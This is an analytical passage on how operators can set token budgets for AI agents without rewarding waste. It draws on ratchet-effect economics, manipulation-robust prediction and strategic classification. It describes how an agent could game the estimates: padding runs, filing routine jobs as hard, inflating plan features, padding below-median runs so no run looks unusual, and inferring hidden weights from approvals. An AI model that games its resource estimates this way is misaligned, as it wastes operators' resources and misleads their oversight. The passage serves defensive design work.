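A simple way to use the record is to move the estimate part of the way towards each new result:

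next estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × last usage

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3 and a bug fix uses 1.5 million tokens against an estimate of 1.2 million, the next estimate is 1.29 million.

Suppose the agent wastes one token today. The next estimate rises by α tokens, the one after that by α(1 − α), then by α(1 − α)², and so on. Whatever the value of α, these increases add up to exactly one token. Leaving the safety margin aside, one wasted token therefore returns one token of later budget in total. A smaller α only spreads the return over more periods, which deters an agent only if it cares less about later budgets than about the next one. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the return is

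αγ / (1 − γ(1 − α))

For γ = 0.95, the agent gets back 0.85 tokens for each token it wastes at α = 0.3, and 0.49 at α = 0.05. Because the ceiling is (1 + m) times the estimate, a safety margin of 25 percent raises these figures to 1.06 and 0.61. With that margin, the agent gets back slightly more than it wasted at α = 0.3.

These returns matter only relative to what the wasted token was worth to the agent. If the agent has to hand back whatever it doesn't use, it loses nothing by wasting a token, and even a return of 0.49 is a gain. An operator can change this by letting the agent carry unused tokens over to later jobs. Wasting tokens is then a net loss under the slower rule, but the agent also keeps any extra tokens that an inaccurate estimate gave it.

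The effect compounds if the agent uses its whole budget every time. Its usage is then (1 + m) times the estimate, so each update multiplies the estimate by 1 + αm. With a 25 percent margin and α = 0.3, the estimate for the same bug fix grows by 7.5 percent per period and doubles in about ten periods. With α = 0.05, doubling takes about 56 periods.

The slower rule is less accurate when true usage changes. Suppose usage rises by d tokens each period. Each update moves the estimate by α times its distance from the latest usage, so the estimate also rises by d only when that distance is d/α. The lag is 3.3d at α = 0.3 and 20d at α = 0.05. If the bug fix needs 12,000 more tokens each period, the slow estimate trails by 240,000. When the fix needs 1.2 million tokens, the estimate is 0.96 million and the ceiling is 1.2 million, so about half of honest runs stop before they finish.

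If costs are stable, however, the slower rule is more accurate because it averages over more runs. An estimate updated in this way varies √(α/(2 − α)) times as much as a single run. Given the 34 percent run-to-run variation derived earlier from repeated coding runs, the slower rule remains more accurate until costs drift by more than about 8,000 tokens per period, or 0.7 percent of the cost of the fix.

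| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Later budget per wasted token, γ = 0.95, no margin | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| The same with a 25% margin | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Growth per period if the agent spends everything | 7.5% | 1.25% |
| Lag when costs drift by d per period | 3.3d | 20d |
| Typical error from run-to-run variation | 14% | 5% |

A new model can suddenly change the number of tokens a job uses by more than a million. The faster rule adjusts for half of that change in two periods, while the slower rule takes fourteen. But the operator knows when it replaces a model, so it can restart the record then and use the slower rule the rest of the time.

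### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied this incentive in factories. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the use of current performance to set future targets as almost universal in economic planning. A factory that beats its target gets a harder one, so its manager has to weigh a bonus now against tougher targets later. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect. An agent has the same incentive when its budget is based on its past usage. Suppose it learns to fix bugs with 0.3 million fewer tokens. If it uses fewer, its later estimates will fall by about that much, so it has a reason to keep using as many as before.

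Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied salespeople at CCU, Chile's largest drinks producer. Since 2014, one division had set each month's sales goal by a fixed formula, adding 25 percent of sales one month earlier, 15 percent of sales two months earlier, 10 percent of sales three months earlier and 50 percent of sales in the same month a year earlier. These weights sum to one, as in the updating rule, so one extra case of beer sold raises later goals by one case in total.

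In other parts of the company, supervisors chose the goals themselves, and some raised them much more than others after a good month. In August 2016 CCU moved those salespeople to the formula. Their goals then depended less on past sales if their supervisor had raised goals sharply after good months, and more if their supervisor had raised them only a little. Where this dependence fell by one standard deviation, sales rose by 19 percent on average. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing it would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent. They treat that as an upper bound, because no firm can credibly promise never to look at past results.

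Introducing some ratcheting reduced sales the most, by twice as much as going from average to high ratcheting. If AI agents responded the same way, an operator who cut α from 0.3 to 0.05 would gain less than the size of the cut suggests, because some dependence on past usage would remain.

Salespeople also sold less per day as they approached and passed their monthly goal. Their daily sales were 8.3 percent lower when they had reached between 80 and 90 percent of the goal than when they had reached less than 80 percent, and 27 percent lower once they had passed 120 percent. Bojilov and colleagues attribute this to ratcheting, but the commission scheme may explain some of the later decline, because commissions stop rising at 125 percent of the goal.

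Not every workplace has a ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval's *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. CCU faces little competition for its sales staff. An operator could create some competition by letting several agents bid for the same job, as long as they don't all bid alike.

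### Rewarding accurate forecasts

In 1971 the Soviet Union began a reform meant to get honest forecasts from factory managers. Under the old rules, managers gained by understating how much they could produce. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman explains why the reform might work. The planners announce a tentative target and three bonus rates, and the manager then chooses a target. A higher target raises the planned bonus, and the planners later add to or deduct from that bonus depending on how actual output compares with the manager's target. Weitzman adds that a government could use the same scheme to learn the likely cost of a pilot nuclear reactor from the firm that builds it.

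For a token budget, let x₀ be the operator's tentative figure, x the agent's forecast and *a* its actual spending. Starting from a fixed sum R₀, the agent's reward is

R₀ + r₂(x₀ − x) + r₁(x − a) if a ≤ x

R₀ + r₂(x₀ − x) − r₃(a − x) if a > x

where 0 < r₁ < r₂ < r₃. The agent earns more for a saving that it forecast than for one that it didn't, and it loses most for an overrun.

Suppose the rates are 0.7, 1 and 1.3 points per 100,000 tokens, which matches the minimum gaps in the Soviet guidelines. The operator's tentative figure is 1.5 million tokens, and the agent knows that the bug fix will take 1.2 million. On top of the fixed sum, an honest forecast earns 3 points, a forecast of 1.6 million earns 1.8, and a forecast of 1 million earns 2.4.

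An agent that is unsure of the cost does best with a forecast that it has a certain chance of keeping to. Raising the forecast by one token costs it r₂. In return it gains r₁ if the run comes in below the forecast and r₃ if the run goes over. These balance when the chance of staying within the forecast is

(r₃ − r₂) / (r₃ − r₁)

With the rates above, that chance is 50 percent, so the agent reports the median cost. If the operator raises r₃ to 3.7, it rises to 90 percent, and the forecast already includes a safety margin.

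The scheme gets the agent to report its best forecast, but agents' best forecasts of their own costs are often poor. The reward also has to matter to the agent. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested followed payoffs stated in their instructions, so points might work. Token rewards are more awkward. *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations* (Miller and Murrell, 1984) found that only one bonus function gives planners an efficient outcome, and that it also fixes how much each manager earns. If the planners also care how earnings are distributed, no bonus function is optimal. An operator who rewards agents with tokens presumably cares which tasks receive them.

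Weitzman also says that the scheme doesn't fully remove the ratchet problem. The Soviet version weakened the problem by fixing the targets and rates for five years at a time. An operator who instead sets x₀ by the updating rule brings much of it back. Suppose the agent is about to finish a run below its forecast. Each 100,000 tokens it saves earn 0.7 points. Wasting them raises later tentative figures, which is worth 0.85 points at α = 0.3 and γ = 0.95, so the agent does better to waste tokens until it reaches its forecast. It also gains by forecasting higher from the start, at a level it would stay within two times in three instead of one time in two. At α = 0.05, wasting the 100,000 tokens would earn only 0.49 points, so saving them would be better.

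Some economists would give up such targets. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that tying pay to budgets leads managers and their superiors to lie when they set the budget, and then to game the results. Weitzman had considered rewarding output without any target, but objected that planners need forecasts to coordinate production. An operator who has to reserve computing capacity in advance also needs forecasts.

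### Padding to keep or gain resources

In slides for *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), a paper on sharing a data centre's processors and memory among its users, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time. Some users raised their utilisation by running loops that did no useful work. The slides don't include the company's name or the number of users who did this, so the case is evidence that people inflate their usage, but not of how often.

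Users gain nothing from such padding under the paper's allocation rule, which equalizes each user's share of the resource they use most heavily. In one example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. One user's tasks need 1 processor and 4 GB each, and the other's need 3 processors and 1 GB. The first user can run three tasks and the second two, which gives each user two thirds of their most heavily used resource. If the first user padded every task to 6 GB, only two would fit into that share. But the rule only divides a fixed pool, so an operator still needs another way to find out how much of each resource a task should need.

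Better measurements of spending under a similar incentive come from government agencies. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the budget year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. About 9 percent of the year's spending therefore fell in one week, compared with 2 percent if spending were even. Information technology projects from the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings, which points to waste, although a careful agency might also spend late because it held a reserve for unexpected needs. Liebman and Mahoney tested the incentive to spend money before it expires, not the incentive to spend more in order to raise the next budget. An agent that must return unused tokens faces the first incentive even if the operator never updates its estimates.

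In 2026 news outlets reported that Amazon employees were padding their use of AI. Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week and tracked token consumption on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report that some staff raised their counts by using an in-house agent tool to automate unnecessary tasks. The report rests on few sources, and Maruccia's *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers* mentions three employees. Amazon's policy told managers not to consider AI usage when they evaluated staff, but the sources said some did anyway.

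At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard, since taken down, that gave heavy users titles such as "Cache Wizard", according to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*. By July, employers were seeing costs rise without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). At the end of October, Amazon was warning workers to stop padding their usage, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing"* (2026). These cases involved people rather than AI agents, and the employees wanted to look productive, not to win larger budgets. But they really did use the tokens, so even a perfectly accurate meter would have included the padding in its count.

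### False records and real waste

If the operator relies on the agent's own log, the agent can record usage that never took place. Metering prevents this, but it doesn't stop the agent from actually wasting resources.

A meter also doesn't verify what kind of work the tokens were used for. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cloud provider that set separate quotas for two kinds of processing. Some users who found one quota too low ran that work under the other. An agent that categorizes its own jobs could make routine bug fixes appear to need more tokens by filing a difficult job as one. The operator can prevent this by assigning the categories itself.

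Some tokens are hard for an operator to meter. Commercial providers often hide the reasoning that a model produces before its answer but still charge for it, so the operator has only the provider's count. The provider has a reason to exaggerate that count, and an inflated count would enter the agent's record even if the agent were honest.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, propose a check called PALACE. They train a small language model to predict the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. They then train a separate add-on for each field, such as mathematics or coding, by giving predictions a higher reward the closer they are to the true number. A simple classifier chooses the add-on for each new question. PALACE flags an answer if the provider's count is too far from the prediction.

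With one of the four base models, predictions were within 33 percent of the true number for 87 percent of general questions, but for only 59 to 62 percent of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. An auditor therefore often couldn't distinguish padding by a third from its own prediction error. Adding up many answers helps, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But the totals for whole datasets were still off by about 6 to 14 percent, and an auditor with an unknown bias could miss padding smaller than that indefinitely.

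PALACE also has to learn from example data that the provider releases. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider can mislead any audit whose evidence comes from the provider. An operator who checks an agent's usage against the agent's own account of its work has the same problem.

### Why waste hides in noisy runs

Suppose an agent pads its resource usage by 20 percent on every run. With the usual variation between runs, an operator that knew how much each job would use without padding would need about 22 jobs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Usually the operator doesn't know this and has to compare the agent with one it trusts, which takes about 43 runs from each agent on jobs of the same difficulty.

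By then the padding has raised the estimate. The updating rule with α = 0.3 adds 97 percent of the padding to the estimate within ten jobs, and even the slower rule adds 89 percent within 43. The operator would have to lower the estimate to remove the effect, and could not recover the tokens already spent.

An agent can also pad its usage without changing the high end of the record. If it raised every run below the median up to the median, its average usage would rise by about 10 percent, but no run would look unusually large. An operator should therefore look for missing low-usage runs as well as for high-usage ones. With normal variation, about one run in six should use less than 71 percent of the median. Some jobs have a high minimum usage that no agent can avoid, so a lack of low-usage runs doesn't prove padding. Repeating a few past tasks with a different agent is a more direct check.

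### Medians and trimmed averages

An operator can limit the influence of a few padded runs by using the median of the record instead of the mean. Suppose an agent has fixed ten similar bugs, using 1.2 million tokens on each of nine and 6 million on the other. The mean is 1.68 million, 40 percent higher than it would be without the largest run, but the median is still 1.2 million. A milder version is to drop the tenth of runs that used the most tokens and the tenth that used the fewest, then average the rest.

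Neither the median nor the trimmed average helps if the agent pads most of its runs. If it adds 20 percent to every run, both rise by 20 percent, just as the mean does. These methods protect best against rare, large waste, which is also the easiest kind for a human reviewer to notice.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much honest costs vary. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation σ, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of

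exp(σ²/2)

The table gives σ as a spread, which is the factor between a typical run and one a standard deviation above it. Smékal's repeated runs had a typical spread of 1.34. A record that mixes small and large jobs could easily have a spread of 3.

| Estimate taken from the record | Share of runs the agent must pad to move it without limit | Shortfall below the true mean, spread 1.34 | Shortfall below the true mean, spread 3 |
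|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A single run | None | None |
| Mean without the top and bottom tenth | More than a tenth | 2% | 30% |
| Median | About half | 4% | 45% |

For repeated jobs of one kind, the median is therefore a defence that loses little accuracy, because the mean is only 1.04 times as high. For the mixed record, the mean is 1.83 times the median, so an operator who multiplied the median by the number of jobs would set aside little more than half of the tokens needed. Sorting the record into groups of similar jobs reduces the spread but leaves fewer runs in each group.

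The operator can also multiply the median by exp(σ²/2) to recover the mean. But if it calculates σ from all the runs, a few padded ones can raise the correction. If they increase the measured spread, e^σ, from 1.34 to 2, the correction rises from 1.04 to 1.27. Measuring the spread from the middle half of the runs prevents most of this increase.

The median is also fairer to honest agents after an overrun. When a run stops at its ceiling, the meter records the ceiling instead of what the job would have needed, which pulls the mean down. The median doesn't change as long as fewer than half of the runs stop at the ceiling.

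### Other requesters' records

If the operator bases an agent's estimate only on what other agents spent on similar jobs, the agent no longer gains anything from its own waste. But the estimate is less accurate when the agents' work is less similar. Suppose typical costs differ between agents by 30 percent because some work on harder codebases. An estimate from the other agents' spending will then be off by about 30 percent, while the average of ten of the agent's own runs, with the usual variation of 34 percent, would be off by only 11 percent. If the agent has only one past run, excluding it loses no accuracy, because a single run is no better a guide than the other agents' average.

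Averaging past usage over all requesters is a compromise. If 20 requesters share one equally weighted average, an agent that wastes a token raises its own later budgets by a total of a twentieth of a token, and the other 19 requesters receive the rest. The agent has much less reason to waste tokens, but each wasted token still adds a full token to the budgets the operator later grants. IESE Insight, a business-school publication, similarly advises managers to set targets using results from other branches, divisions and competitors, and not only an employee's own past results, so that one person's exceptional effort doesn't become the new standard.

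Pooling works only if the requesters behave independently. If all 20 are copies of one model and each wastes a token, the shared average rises by a full token, so each copy gains as much as it would have from its own record. More generally, if a share ρ of the requesters are copies that pad alike, the average rises by ρ tokens for each token that every copy wastes. With 15 copies among 20 requesters, it rises by 0.75 tokens. Excluding each agent's own record barely changes this, because 14 of the remaining 19 requesters are still copies. Using the median doesn't prevent the manipulation either, because the copies make up more than half of the requesters.

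People usually have to coordinate to act this way. Bojilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Cardella and Depew (2018) in which people restricted their output when the experimenters measured it individually. When only the group's total counted, they did so only if they could talk to one another. Copies of one model may not need to talk, because they share the same training and often the same instructions. If training gave the model a wasteful habit, every copy has it. Adding more copies makes the average steadier but no closer to the true cost.

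An operator should therefore count the models in a pool rather than the agents. Twenty agents that run on two models are closer to two independent requesters than to twenty. If an agent can start helper agents, their usage should count toward that agent's record, or it could waste tokens under their names.

Records from different models are more independent but harder to compare, because the models use different amounts of resources. The operator can adjust for this with a conversion factor, such as 1.5 if the agent's model usually uses 50% more than the others. But if the operator calculates that factor from the agent's ordinary runs, and the agent pads all of them, the factor includes the padding. The operator therefore has to calculate it from runs that never influence the agent's budget.

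## The features the estimator gives weight to

A usage record describes earlier jobs, so an estimator also needs features of the new task to tell a difficult bug from an easy one. Examples are the number of files in the plan, the dependencies it mentions or a difficulty label. An agent that knows or guesses which features affect the estimate can change only those parts of its request.

### How weight becomes inflation

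The simplest formula multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the results:

ĉ = Σ w_j x_j

Suppose that shifting feature j by d_j costs the agent κ_j d_j²/2, so that each further step costs more than the last. One unneeded file in a plan looks normal, while twenty invite questions. The cost can include effort and the risk of getting caught, converted into tokens. If the agent values each extra token of estimate at one token, it stops where one more step would cost as much as it gains, which is at

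d_j = w_j / κ_j

and the total inflation is

Σ w_j² / κ_j

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies the same rule to people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm.

Suppose the estimator adds 40,000 tokens for each file in the plan, and κ for files is 4,000. The agent lists 10 unneeded files, which raises the estimate for the bug from 1.2 million to 1.6 million tokens, and it loses the equivalent of 200,000 tokens by doing so. Suppose the estimator also adds 40,000 tokens for each failing test, and the operator runs the tests itself. The agent would have to break something to change the number of failing tests, so κ for tests might be 40,000. The agent then adds only one failing test, which inflates the estimate by 40,000 tokens.

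A feature's weight affects inflation more than how hard the feature is to manipulate, because inflation is proportional to the square of the weight. If the operator halves the weight on files, the agent lists 5 unneeded files instead of 10, and each adds half as much to the estimate. Inflation falls by three quarters, from 400,000 tokens to 100,000.

Standard methods for choosing weights leave out κ. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which one feature predicted the outcome better than another but was eight times easier to manipulate. They applied LASSO, a common method that shrinks weights and drops the least useful features, and it first dropped the feature that was harder to manipulate.

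Nonlinear estimators can also have this weakness. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that requesters can mislead the difficulty estimators some systems use to choose between a cheap and an expensive model.

### Equal and unequal manipulation

If every agent lists 10 unneeded files, the operator can subtract 400,000 tokens from every estimate and lose no accuracy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) make the same point in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper. When everyone is equally good at gaming a formula, they write, everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount and the predictions stay as accurate as before. But the agents still waste resources on the manipulation, and any agent that stops manipulating gets an estimate 400,000 tokens too low.

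Deducting the average inflation fails when some agents pad their plans more than others. If half of them list 10 unneeded files and the other half list none, the average inflation is 200,000 tokens. Subtracting it leaves the manipulators with 200,000 tokens too many and the honest agents with 200,000 too few. The operator can't correct this from the file count, because a plan with 18 files may be for a large bug or for a small bug with unneeded files added.

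The US government makes a uniform deduction of this kind in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who are entitled to public health insurance. It pays an insurer more for members with higher scores for expected cost, and the formula for those scores gives weight to diagnoses that the insurers and their doctors supply. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that the same person's score is 6 to 16 percent higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. The difference was greater where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. A higher score isn't necessarily false, since doctors in traditional Medicare may leave real conditions unrecorded.

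By law, the government must reduce all private plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent. A 5.9 percent reduction almost exactly corrects a score that is 6 percent too high, but leaves one that is 16 percent too high still 9 percent too high. An insurer that recorded diagnoses just as traditional Medicare does would receive 5.9 percent too little. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimated in March 2025 that private plans' scores for that year were about 16 percent higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare, and that excess payments after the reduction were about $40 billion.

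### The best discount

An operator can also reduce the weight itself. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far it should go. A simplified version of their model has one feature, measured in tokens. Let θ be the true cost of a task and g the agent's gaming ability, which plays the role of 1/κ. If the estimator gives the feature a weight of β, the operator observes

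x = θ + βg

The estimate is βx plus a constant that corrects the average. If gaming ability is unrelated to true cost, the average squared error is

(1 − β)²σ_θ² + β⁴σ_g²

where σ_θ and σ_g are the standard deviations of true cost and gaming ability. The first term is the information lost by discounting the feature, and the second is the damage from unequal manipulation.

Let both standard deviations be 1. At full weight, the error is 1.00, because manipulation does as much damage as the feature does good. At zero weight, the error is also 1.00, because the operator quotes the average for every task. The error is lowest where

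2β³ + β = 1

which gives a weight of 0.59 and an error of 0.29.

An operator who didn't know this formula might refit the weight to the latest data whenever agents changed their behaviour. The regression weight for data produced under a weight of β is 1/(1 + β²). Successive refits starting from a weight of 1 give weights of 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, with errors of 0.31, 0.45, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.30. The weight settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Frankel and Kartik give the same weights, 0.68 for repeated refitting and 0.59 for the optimum.

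The operator has to commit to a weight of 0.59, because a higher weight will always seem better on the data. With the weight at 0.59, agents manipulate less and the feature becomes more informative. A regression on the new data then gives a weight of 0.74, which would reduce the error on those data from 0.29 to 0.26. But once the operator adopts that weight, agents manipulate more and the error rises to 0.37. An analyst who judges the estimator by its fit to last month's requests would therefore recommend the wrong change every time.

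Lowering the weight from 0.68 helps because it reduces manipulation, and even a small reduction brings an immediate gain in information. The refitted weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the current data, so a small change in either direction does very little harm.

The best discount depends on how much gaming ability varies compared with how much true cost varies. In the table, an error of 1 is what the operator would get by quoting the average for every task.

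| σ_g / σ_θ | Error at full weight | Refitted weight (error) | Best committed weight (error) | Error at that weight if nobody manipulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.91 (0.05) | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 (0.15) | 0.77 (0.14) | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 (0.32) | 0.59 (0.29) | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.46) | 0.34 |

Most of the gain comes from giving the feature less than full weight, and committing to a weight adds only a little in these cases. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can matter far more when the agents with the highest true values are the worst at gaming. In one extreme case, refitting does hardly better than ignoring the feature, while the committed weight comes close to perfect accuracy. The last column of the table shows the loss of accuracy. The feature would predict cost perfectly if nobody manipulated it, and discounting it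 loses part of that information.

Suppose fixing a bug takes 1.2 million tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 million. Half of the agents are honest, and the other half would add 0.8 million to the feature if it had full weight. At full weight, after the deduction for average inflation, an honest agent with an average bug gets an estimate of 0.8 million and a manipulator with the same bug gets 1.6 million. At the best committed weight, the two estimates are 1.06 and 1.34 million. The gap is much smaller, but an honest agent with a difficult bug that needs 1.6 million still gets an estimate of only 1.30 million, slightly less than a manipulator gets for an average one.

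The model leaves out any relationship between gaming ability and true cost, which an operator would need to consider. The two could be related if, for example, the operator gives its hardest tasks to its most capable agents and those agents are also the best at inflating features. A high feature value is then partly a sign of a difficult task, even when the agent has inflated it. The model also assumes that manipulation leaves the true cost unchanged. In slides with the same title, Frankel and Kartik (2020) add that nonlinear formulas can typically do better, but linear ones are easier to verify and commit to.

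Competition can make commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to other banks. Similarly, if companies sold cost estimators and operators compared them by their fit to recent requests, an estimator that gave less weight to manipulable features would look less accurate than the others.

Refitting may also never produce stable weights. In an artificial example with three features, Björkegren and colleagues found that an ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Refitting reduced the second figure to 1,491, but the next refit raised it to 4,215, and the weights were still alternating after a thousand rounds. An operator who must refit should keep the old data. In a similar example from the 2020 version, refitting to the data from all previous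 rounds reduced the error to 4.4 after three refits and 2.1 after a hundred, compared with 1.9 for a formula that anticipated manipulation from the start.

### Approval as classification

An estimator that only decides whether to approve a request, or which of two budgets to grant, is a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes such a decision as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that labels each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has an input x and can change it to another input y at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is the label minus this cost. Acceptance raises the label by 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if the change costs less than 2. Jury's score is the share of inputs that receive the correct label for their original version.

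For some kinds of cost, Jury's best response is simply to raise the threshold. Suppose an operator wants to give a larger budget to bugs that affect at least 10 files, and agents will list up to four unneeded files to get it. The operator should set the threshold at 14. An agent whose bug affects 10 files will then list four extra files and get the larger budget, while an agent whose bug affects 9 would need five extra and won't list them. This works only if agents that deserve the larger budget also manipulate when their bugs affect fewer than 14 files. An honest agent whose bug affects 12 files gets the smaller budget.

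Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule of this kind whenever the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here the starting point and the end point each have a value, and Contestant's cost is the end point's value minus the starting point's, or zero if that is negative. The squared costs in the linear example don't have this form.

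Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general costs. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even if Jury knows the correct label of every input and the costs behave like distances.

This result concerns the worst case, and "nearly optimal" refers to a margin that shrinks as the number of possible inputs grows. It rules out a general method for estimators whose features interact in complicated ways, for example because a longer file list makes it easier to claim more dependencies. An operator with five features could still find a good rule by trial and error.

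Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that was only approximately correct. It classified more accurately than a standard method even when spammers did only a little gaming. But Jury has to publish a rule and keep to it, like Frankel and Kartik's operator. Hardt and colleagues' main model also gives all contestants the same cost function, so it leaves out the differences between agents that make a linear estimator less accurate.

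### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a discounted formula with real money at stake. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how participants used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which set credit limits partly from such records.

The researchers first measured manipulation costs. In some weeks, the app offered participants a randomly chosen payment for one type of behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and in other weeks they had no reason to change their behaviour. Payment had 49 times as strong an effect on the number of texts people sent as on the number of people they called during working hours, although the figure for texts is imprecise. The estimated cost coefficient, which corresponds to κ, was 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and over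 3 million for changing the average length of calls by one second. Manipulation was also about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant belonged to a certain group, such as people with high incomes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard LASSO formula or to one that anticipated manipulation, each with at most three features. They also randomly chose which participants could see their formula. Those participants could use sliders to calculate how much they would earn by behaving differently.

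The adjusted formula for income cut the weight on outgoing calls by 13 percent and the weight on outgoing texts, which were much easier to manipulate, by 73 percent. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts. The table shows the typical gap between what a formula paid a person and what it should have paid given their real characteristics, averaged over all the characteristics in the experiment.

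| Condition | Standard formula | Adjusted formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for manipulation | $3.66 | $3.74 | +2% |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 | −2% |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 | −11% |

The first and last differences are statistically significant, but the middle one is not. The adjustment reduced accuracy by 8 cents on unmanipulated behaviour and improved it by 51 cents when people knew the formula. If an operator faced the same trade-off, the adjustment would improve average accuracy once roughly one request in eight came from an agent that knew the formula and responded to it.

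These results are better evidence about the damage from manipulation than about the value of the features. Phone use explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in income, which is enough to reduce the typical error by little more than 1 percent. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas could easily be due to chance. People also manipulated less effectively than the researchers' model predicted. The model put the standard formula's error after disclosure at $7.78, but the observed error was $4.64. An AI agent could calculate the best response more exactly than the participants, who had a slider and a week to earn a few dollars.

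An operator could measure an agent's manipulation costs the same way, by giving copies of it randomly chosen weights and recording how the features in their requests change. This would be much cheaper than a field experiment, since the agents would only have to write requests. Even one request from each agent might be enough. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated their cost estimates with one randomly chosen week per person. The results, averaged over many draws, correlated almost perfectly with those from the full data, though any one draw would be noisier.

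The costs don't have to be exact. When the 2020 version's simulation doubled all the costs and ignored the interactions between features, the squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with 3,961 for an ordinary regression. Asking people how much others would manipulate is less reliable. The predictions of 171 people, including researchers and online workers, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

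Dropping every easily manipulated feature avoids having to measure how hard each feature is to manipulate, but it discards useful information. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations with their Kenyan data, this approach sometimes made predictions worse, and in extreme cases it left no useful features. Reducing a feature's weight keeps some of its information, and in Frankel and Kartik's model the best weight to commit to is always above zero.

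### Keeping the formula secret

Hiding the weights might let an operator avoid discounts, and in Kenya this worked fairly well for a short time. Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23 percent. The adjusted formula, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3 percent higher than that of the hidden standard formula. Participants who didn't know the formula mostly guessed wrong, and only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent among those who saw it.

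But the experiment's conditions favoured secrecy, because the researchers made sure that nobody faced a hidden formula after seeing the disclosed one for the same characteristic. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier can leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 from the lender in one day.

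An AI agent that makes hundreds of requests could learn the weights much faster. A linear formula with ten features has only eleven unknown numbers, and every granted budget below the request gives the agent some information about them. If many agents share a model or a memory, they can all use what one of them learns. The operator can slow this down by showing only the granted budget and rounding it to coarse steps, but rounding makes the budgets less precise and they still reveal some information.

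Even while the weights stay secret, an honest agent that doesn't know which features count may leave out the ones the estimator needs. An operator who relies on secrecy also has no reason to lower the weights to allow for manipulation, so the damage is greatest when agents discover them. It's safer to choose weights that would still work if every agent knew them, and then perhaps hide them as well.

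### Random weights and random approval

Changing the weights at random does little against an agent that cares only about its average gain. If the agent doesn't know the weight in advance, it responds to the average weight w̄. It shifts the feature by w̄/κ, which inflates the estimate by w̄²/κ on average, the same as with a fixed weight of w̄.

Suppose the estimator adds either nothing or 80,000 tokens per file, with equal probability, instead of always adding 40,000. The agent still lists 10 unneeded files, and the inflation still averages 400,000 tokens. But an honest agent with 8 files in its plan now gets an estimate that is 320,000 tokens too high or too low. Announcing the weight before each request would be worse, because the agent would list 20 unneeded files whenever the weight was 80,000, and the average inflation would double to 800,000 tokens.

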